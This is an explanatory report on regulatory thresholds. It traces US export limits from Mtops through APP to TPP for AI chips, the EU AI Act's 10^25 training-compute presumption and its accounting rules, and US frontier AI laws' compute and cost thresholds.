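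Neither approach does much about impaired drivers who measure below 5 ng/mL. Prosecutors can still charge them using other evidence, such as an officer's account of their driving. But Logan and colleagues observe that much of the public comes to see a per se limit as the line between legal and illegal, and that drivers with a BAC below 0.08 are rarely prosecuted. For alcohol, that leaves out a minority of dangerous drivers, but in a larger group of 4,799 arrested drivers with signs of cannabis use, many of whom had also been drinking, about 70 percent were below 5 ng/mL.

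## US export limits on computer and chip performance

US export controls have relied on computer speed since the early 1990s. The advantage that a given speed gives a computer's owner over others may change within a year or two, whereas the relation between blood alcohol and crash risk changed little in half a century. Companies need a license to send computers above a stated speed to certain countries, and since 2022 the same has been true of AI chips. Fast computers are "dual-use" goods because the same machine can forecast the weather or help a country refine its nuclear weapons with fewer tests. The controls aim to keep the military uses from rivals while preserving American companies' civilian sales.

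### From 195 to 190,000 Mtops

From 1991 to 2006, US export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. Manufacturers calculated the rating from the processors' design and did not have to time the machine on a real task. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit back to 195 Mtops in 1992.

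In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any computer, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Most of the debate concerned the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. For a few years military buyers there faced a lower limit than civilian ones. The table gives the level, in Mtops, above which an exporter needed a license. From 1996 onward, the figures are for exports to the third tier.

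| Change | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the US export limit on computer performance was raised seven times, increasing nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limit doubled about once a year. In the 17 months after August 2000, it rose almost sevenfold.

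Other numbers in the same rules lagged behind. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping computers above a second, lower level, and by law a change to that level took effect only 180 days after the president had reported to Congress. When the license limit rose to 28,000 Mtops in August 2000, the notification level therefore stayed at 12,500 until Federal Register (2000) raised it, effective February 26, 2001. Another provision exempted computers of up to 500 Mtops from a special license review, but it covered nothing once the relevant control level passed 500 in 1998. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure while raising the main one.

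### Why ordinary computers kept reaching the limit

The August 2000 increase shows how officials chose the limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor that summer rated between 3,000 and 4,000 Mtops. The industry expected a processor rated at 6,100 by the fall, a four-processor computer at about 24,000, and an eight-processor computer at 26,000 early the next year. The administration set the limit at 28,000, just above the eight-processor computer's rating, and called that level "realistic and enforceable".

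Processors were getting faster and manufacturers were putting more of them into each machine, so the two gains multiplied. The 28,000 limit lasted about five months before President Clinton announced the next one. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, and many desktops would have needed a license for export to China under the 1996 civilian limit.

A weapons calculation needs the same amount of arithmetic however fast commercial computers become. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-Mtops supercomputer, which is slower than any machine the limits restricted after 1994. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 Mtops. The law required the president to justify each increase in the limits to Congress by addressing foreign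 availability, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The August 2000 justification mentioned 22 applications and did not assess what any particular country would gain from them.

Two years later GAO found that the availability argument was weak too. The Bush administration had raised the limit to 190,000, saying that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors by early 2002. As of May 2002 only Unisys was making one, so the limit, which computers had repeatedly overtaken, was now ahead of the market. Several of the other companies told GAO that they had no plans to make one, for lack of software and customers. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, because the industry had already made its case informally.

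One argument for the increases is that a license requirement denies a rival nothing if it can buy the same machine elsewhere. Another is that hardware is only part of what a weapons program needs. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, relies on data from real tests, which few countries have. GAO replied that the president's report had left out China and Russia, which had already shown that they could use such machines. The United States coordinates these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 33 countries, but it made the increase without waiting for the other members to agree. They accepted the same figure that December, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

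### Clusters and the metric of 2006

In 2000, GAO called the whole control system ineffective. Its most serious criticism was that the rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from off-the-shelf parts, two and a half times the new limit. The connections added only 10 to 30 percent to the price of the computers, and the software was widely available. A research center in India, a third-tier country, had a cluster.

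Adding up the ratings of the machines in a cluster overstates its performance, because the machines spend time dividing the work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters reached up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. In 2002 the State Department held that clusters had made the limits unenforceable, while a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a single large machine. Both could be right, because a cluster's performance depends on the problem, and some problems can't be divided at all.

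Mtops had faults even as a rating for single computers. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 concluded that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rules also rated a computer as shipped, so an exporter could sell a machine with four processor slots but only one processor, below the limit, and the buyer could add the other three later.

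The possible replacements also had faults. Counting processors would be simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. A standard speed test would reflect real performance better, but designers could tune their machines to the test, and the results would depend on the operating system.

In April 2006 the bureau replaced Mtops with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar countries had adopted the previous December. The formula adds up the processors in a machine:

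APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of special-order supercomputers. W is 0.3 for all other processors. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT).

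Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through an ordinary processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and produces two results per cycle:

2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052 trillion operations a second

0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

A server with four of these processors rates 0.00624 WT. A cluster of 1,024 such servers linked by Ethernet, the usual office network, has the same rating, because the rules count only its fastest server. But a Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of equally fast processors, 4,096, rates 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit, because it connects them through a network that Cray designed.

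The bureau had stopped counting computing power it could not control. It chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. APP therefore reflects both a machine's speed and how hard it is to obtain. That makes sense for an export control, though an Ethernet cluster may be just as useful to a weapons designer whose calculations split easily among many machines.

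Changing the metric meant converting the other limits in the rules from Mtops to WT, and the ratio between the two differs from chip to chip. For some limits, the bureau looked for a chip at the old limit, calculated its APP in WT and rounded up. An anti-terrorism limit of 6 Mtops, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. Replacing LIBOR was easier because the old and new interest rates had years of overlapping history.

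The 1998 statute also complicated the change because it named the old formula, composite theoretical performance. The president reported to Congress under that statute to establish the new limit, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the justification did not fully meet the law's requirements. The Wassenaar countries raised the limit under the new metric, APP, at several later meetings, including those of 2011 and 2015, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) record.

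### AI chips built to fit the rules

APP ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. This made sense in 2006, because short operations, which cheap processors used for sound and video, had inflated Mtops ratings by as much as a factor of two. But AI developers came to train their models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and a chip that could only do arithmetic on those would have an APP of zero.

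For AI chips the bureau therefore uses a different measure, which it now calls Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. The multiplication keeps a manufacturer from lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different format, and if the results differ, the rules use the highest. The rules count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. They also use the chip's speed on ordinary data, without the shortcut of skipping zeros that lets manufacturers advertise figures twice as high.

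The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition addressed clusters, since training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100, NVIDIA's previous top chip, met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a product of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

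The rule covered only chips that reached both the processing and connection-speed limits, so NVIDIA needed to lower only one of the two figures. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 slowed in the same way. Its processing score was still more than three times the limit, but it needed no license. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers worked hard to compensate for the slower connections.

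In October 2023 the bureau removed the connection speed requirement and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. With that limit alone, a customer could have bought four chips that were each a quarter of an H100, because each would have a TPP of only about 3,958. The new rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4, and a quarter of it would have the same density. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if their density was 5.92 or more. A milder set of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

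NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, falls within the range the rule left unrestricted. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is the same 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. These figures, like the merger prices just below the filing threshold, are hard to explain except by the rule.

The H20 was also better than its TPP suggests because it could read from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100. A chatbot writing an answer rereads the model's parameters from memory every few words, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The 2023 rule measured a chip's usefulness for training and largely missed its usefulness for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. That summer the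 government reversed itself and agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue.

### The two rules of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

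The rule that followed, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses its numbers in a new way. Exporters still need a license. But if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now judge the application case by case, where previously they would have presumed a refusal. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, by a company that installs AI hardware, sets two chips against these limits:

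| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |

As in August 2000, officials seem to have picked the products first and then drawn the line just above them.

This rule makes it harder than earlier ones did to design a chip to fit the limit. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), it covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. It also caps the total processing power of a product's exports to China at half that of the maker's shipments of the product to American customers. If a company has sold 400,000 of a chip at home, it may send up to 200,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

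The rule is also meant to stop exporters from manipulating the measurements. If they don't count a data link between the chip and its memory as connection speed, they must include it in the memory figure, wherever the memory is located. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, whereas under Mtops and APP a calculation from the design was enough.

Exporters must also certify that their sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. In 2025, Congress had considered a similar priority for domestic buyers in the GAIN AI Act but left it out of that year's defense bill.

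Limits on chip shipments to China don't stop Chinese customers from using chips in other countries over the internet. In January 2026, the House passed a bill on this, the Remote Access Security Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security then used its existing powers to issue a rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments.

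Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model is highly capable. So the permitted amount is enough to train a substantial model, though slowly.

The November rule counts clusters, a practice dropped with the 2006 metric. It adds together data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid a license just by spreading chips over several buildings. Counting is more practical now because very few companies supply the chips and the data centers are large. Avoidance is still possible, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027,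 and the firm expects the 12 million figure and the method of adding data centers together to be among the main disputes.

### A threshold that follows the best open model

All of these limits were fixed numbers that officials had to keep revising. GAO's 2000 report described two ways to make the limit rise with the technology, without a presidential report each time. Sandia National Laboratory suggested setting it at a multiple of the speed of processors then in mass production. Other experts wanted to tie it to the list of the 500 fastest computers, so that a machine would need a license only if it was fast enough to make the list, or some part of it such as the top 100. A government official objected that an index based on sales had nothing to do with national security.

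The Biden administration came close to using such a threshold for AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. It also contained the first export control on model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the figure that later appeared in state safety laws. It did not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models less powerful than the best open one.

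If "powerful" means training compute, the second exemption turns the fixed number into a minimum:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the largest open model

The exemption had no effect when the rule came out. The threshold stood at 10^26 operations because Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model whose developer had published its training compute, had used only 3.8 × 10^25. If someone had then released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would immediately have stopped covering a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

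This is sensible for an export control, which is meant to keep something from rivals and can't do so once they can download an equivalent. The official's objection to the sales index still partly applies, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a similar one is free, but a license requirement would no longer reduce the danger. A law that requires developers to test their models has a different purpose, and the release of an open model would be a poor reason to stop testing closed ones.

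The exemption would have needed a way to compare models. Training compute is the simpler measure, but an efficient open model can match a closed one trained with several times as much. The closed model would then remain controlled even though rivals already had its equal. Comparing performance avoids that problem but requires choosing which tests to use, and the best open model may be better than a closed one at programming and worse at biology. Compute is also easier to manipulate. A developer could free its better models from the control by publishing a mediocre one trained wastefully with 5 × 10^26 operations, although training at that scale would be expensive.

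In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

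## The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied its license requirement directly to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has a more limited role. The legal test is what a model can do, and the threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof.

If a model meets the test, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

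### Presumption, notification and rebuttal

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the required level of capability rises as AI improves, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was among the most advanced. A new model trained with that much compute in 2026 probably isn't, but the presumption still applies to it.

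A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep track of the total in case it passes the threshold later.

With the notification, the provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. It bears the burden of proof and can use test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold and accept only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Digital Markets Act has almost the same wording for gatekeepers, and the General Court read it strictly against ByteDance. A provider can't rebut the presumption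 with safeguards, such as showing that its model refuses dangerous requests. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must use the seven criteria in Annex XIII to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above the threshold. Under *Article 52* of the Act, the provider can request a reassessment after six months. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

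The European Commission considers a model classified from the moment it meets the capability test, so in principle a highly capable model below the compute threshold needs no designation. But its provider has no duty to notify anyone, and when the Commission issued the guidelines, it had not yet specified how to measure high impact capabilities. The test therefore has little practical effect below 10^25 until the Commission acts. Official descriptions of the law differ accordingly. The European Parliament's research summary *AI Act* (2025) describes general-purpose models as regulated "according to their capabilities", while a European Commission FAQ calls the capability test the "compute threshold condition".

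### What goes into the total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex applies this rule to some borderline activities. These include generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, and distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" that is usually larger.

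| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
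| Exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score the main model's answers | No |

Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10 counts the compute used to generate all 100. Every operation also counts equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. US chip controls, by contrast, multiply operations by bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can finish training in roughly half the time on an H100, but its total under the AI Act stays the same.

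The total also keeps growing after release, because everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model, even if the provider sells the result under a new name. Suppose the main run takes 9 × 10^24 operations and each of two later updates takes 6 × 10^23. The second update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission about a model that is already on sale. The rule prevents a company from dividing one large training effort into several "models" that are each below the threshold.

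Providers may choose their own estimation method, but one wrong assumption can use up the permitted 30 percent margin of error. For one model in the annex, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours on H100 chips by the chip's peak speed and assumes that the chips reached half of it, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If they actually reached 35 percent, the total would be 4.6 × 10^23, which is 30 percent lower. Outsiders have to guess this percentage, which the provider knows.

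### The 10^23 line and the one-third rule

The European Commission uses a separate, much lower figure to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission expects a model to qualify if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below 10^23.

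The act's preamble gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size. The estimates depended more on the amount of training text than on model size. One model with 3.8 billion parameters came to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold, while another with only 600 million came to 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer had used eleven times as much text. The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the act was not meant for models like the smallest in its sample, which universities and research nonprofits had built.

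Only computing that directly changes the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23. Generating private synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not the lower one, so the same model can have two official compute totals.

Many companies don't train models from scratch but adapt somebody else's. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself if its changes take more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, on 10 billion tokens of clinical text:

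Computing used: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22

One-third threshold: (3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25

The company has used about one five-hundredth of the computing power that would make it a provider. To reach the threshold, it would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. On 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that would take about a year. If it did, the new model would count as having systemic risk because the original does, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

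If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and neither knows nor can estimate how much computing went into the original, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. If the original's developer had used 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold based on that figure would have been 10^26, about 30 times higher. A company that modifies a secretive developer's model can therefore take on duties it would have avoided with better information, much as Zalando's lack of records increased its user count.

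The rule on modified models is likely to affect few companies in the near future. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, knew of no existing modification large enough to make the modifier a new provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission calls the rule forward-looking and expects more cases as companies spend more on modifying models.

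The rule is also based on the assumption that a small amount of computing makes only a small difference. But Heim and Koessler found that improvements made with little compute after the main training run can help a model as much as several times its original training compute would. A company could also train away a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines would then leave the original provider responsible for the model's systemic risks, even if it does not know about the change.

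### What the count leaves open

The exclusion of teacher models is probably the largest gap. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations. The teacher, which uses 200 billion parameters for each token, generates a trillion tokens of text. A student with 70 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those the teacher generated.

Writing the text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23

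Training the student: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24

The official total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 2.05 × 10^26, more than 20 times the threshold.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. They argue that a law which doesn't close it may achieve little, and they welcomed the Commission's draft because it counted a teacher's compute toward its student's total. The final guidelines dropped that rule. The change is reasonable in that the rule would have made a developer that makes ten small models from one large one report ten very large totals, and the act already covers a teacher that is on the market. But a developer may keep the teacher to itself. The guidelines treat internal use as putting a model on the market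 if it is essential to a product or service for others, and it isn't clear whether training a student qualifies.

Discarded work raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains five candidate models with 4 × 10^24 operations each and releases the best one. Casper and colleagues would count all five, for a total of 2 × 10^25. The guidelines would probably count only the released model, because training the other four did not change its parameters. This distinction is hard to defend on principle, since the guidelines do count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded. It is easier to apply, though, because a company's research is never neatly divided between products, and Casper and colleagues accept that it will remain unclear whether some activities should count.

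They would also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers close to the threshold have no reason to cut that work. The Commission excludes safety testing but counts safety training, because the training changes the model's parameters. An exemption would cause disputes of its own, since developers could present ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that an auditor can check, but concede that these would raise companies' costs and give more people access to sensitive information.

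They also propose a separate threshold for money. Paying people to write training text is expensive but takes no computing, while generating it with a model lowers spending but takes a lot of computing, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. If passing either threshold is enough, a developer can't escape the rules by making this trade. The AI Act has only the computing threshold.

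### From four models to dozens

The number of models above 10^25 has grown quickly since EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, lists 33 models that it believes passed the threshold, the newest from mid-2025. Only four of these had been announced when the negotiators reached agreement: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, still described the developers of such models as a "handful of companies".

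*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's own projection, built from the main inputs to AI development, extends to 2030.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | At least 2 |
| End of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 103–306 | 45–148 |
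| 2030 (Epoch AI) | – | More than 200 |

The historical figures are estimates, because many developers no longer publish the necessary details. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as highly precise and ten as speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold but might be above it. For many of the rest, Epoch used test scores to estimate how much computing a model with such scores would normally need. The AI Act does the reverse and uses computing to infer capability.

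Epoch checked this method on models whose training compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The method tends to overestimate the training compute of efficient models. Outside estimates are good enough to show the trend, but the Commission couldn't safely use them to accuse a company of failing to notify it.

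The largest models have also moved well beyond the threshold. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the four in 2023, used about five times the threshold's training compute by Epoch's estimate. Grok 3, from early 2025, used about 46 times. To stay as close to the largest model in 2025 as it was in 2023, the threshold would have had to rise to about 9 × 10^25, nearly the 10^26 in US laws.

The cost of a training run that reaches 10^25 floating-point operations has fallen. In 2024 the Commission put it at tens of millions of euros. On H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, such a run takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many companies that are not leading the field can afford that.

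### A duty to update "when necessary"

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the training-compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The article's examples of developments that could justify a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The wording gives the European Commission a duty to update the threshold but also a great deal of discretion, because the Commission judges when an update is necessary. The FTC, by contrast, must adjust the merger thresholds every year. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes itself as "empowered" to adjust the figure, which makes the duty sound optional. The General Court took the difference between "may" and "shall" seriously in the supervisory fee cases, but anyone who sued the Commission for inaction on the compute threshold would first have to show that an update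 had become necessary.

Pressure for an update began before the rules applied. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Tripling the threshold, for example, would exempt two models on Epoch's list from the French company Mistral, which were trained with about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Experts with no companies to protect, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief the member states on its plans in September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from a wider simplification of EU digital law.

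In October 2025 the Commission's research service published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study recommended reviewing the threshold at regular intervals. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

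Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The wider simplification became law in July as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but in September Article 51 still gave the figure as 10^25. By early December 2026 there was no known delegated act changing the figure and no known decision designating a model below it.

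Enforcement has therefore begun with the original threshold in place. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

### A predictable number or an accurate one

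The delay helps companies because they know the threshold in advance. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations can budget for the duties before it rents any chips. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main run. This works only if the threshold is unlikely to change between then and the model's release.

The act's test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a fixed threshold fits it less well each year. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would fix most of this mismatch. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Most of the others no longer match the best models of 2026. But a new, more efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might match the best models, and the higher threshold would miss it.

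Rebuttal could in theory replace updating the threshold, since the provider of a modest new model can argue that it is no longer near the frontier. This was workable for four models, but with 200 the Commission would have to examine test results case by case, which a numerical threshold is supposed to avoid. Small providers would also have to pay to make the argument and to comply with the duties until they won.

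A relative threshold would adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest training run so far. It would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. But a company couldn't work out its own duties without knowing how much computing its largest competitor had used, which is often secret. One huge run could also exempt many models at once.

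Some critics object to relying on a single number. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels research center, argues that the compute thresholds depart from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the act. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute for now but asks for a test of capabilities as an alternative. It concedes that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests and new tests keep replacing old ones, so a company couldn't rely on test results alone for legal certainty.

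Reviews on fixed dates look like the best compromise. Casper and colleagues suggest updating thresholds every three or six months, which is probably too often for developers whose projects take longer. A yearly review, with each new figure applying only to training runs that start after it, would let developers plan and still limit the drift.

Any increase would also make designation more important, because the Commission would have to find the efficient models that the new threshold missed. To do that, it needs usable criteria for judging capability, but it has given those criteria a lower priority for 2026.

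## Compute and revenue thresholds in US frontier AI laws and bills

The EU's presumption applies to any developer whose model passes 10^25 operations, however small the company. American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher, and most have combined it with a financial threshold to spare smaller companies.

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs of that size. No known model had used that much computing at the time. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

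President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislatures kept its compute threshold in later laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in US bills to the order. Copying the figure saved each legislature the work of choosing one, and it gives developers a single total to track in every state. As a result, several statutes now use a number that officials chose in 2023 as a stopgap.

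### The price of a training run

California's SB 1047 added a $100 million training-cost condition to the 10^26 threshold. A developer would have had to estimate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. A company that owned its chips, or got them cheaply from an investor, would therefore have calculated the same cost for the same training run as one that rented them.

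This condition tied the law's scope to the rental price of chips. An H100 running at about 40 percent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour: 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

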